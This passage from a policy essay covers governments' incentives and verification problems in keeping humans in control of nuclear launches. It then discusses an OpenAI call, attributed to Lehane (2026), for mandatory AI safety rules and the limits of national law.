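Governments have less reason to break the promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches than the other promises. An accidental launch would probably destroy the country that made it, so each government has a selfish reason to keep a person in charge whatever its enemies do. The promise is hard to verify, however, because inspectors can count missiles but can't easily tell whether launch software requires a human order. A government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike may be tempted to change that software in secret.

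For companies, the obvious remedy is a law that slows them all down together. Writing for OpenAI, Lehane (2026) acknowledges in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the leading companies largely set their own rules on the most serious risks. He asks Congress for mandatory safety requirements and shared standards on when development should slow or stop. Such rules would suit OpenAI because its rivals would face the same burdens, but that isn't an argument against them. A national law would still not cover foreign developers, and the talks in Geneva show how slowly governments agree on limits when the strongest expect to win the race.
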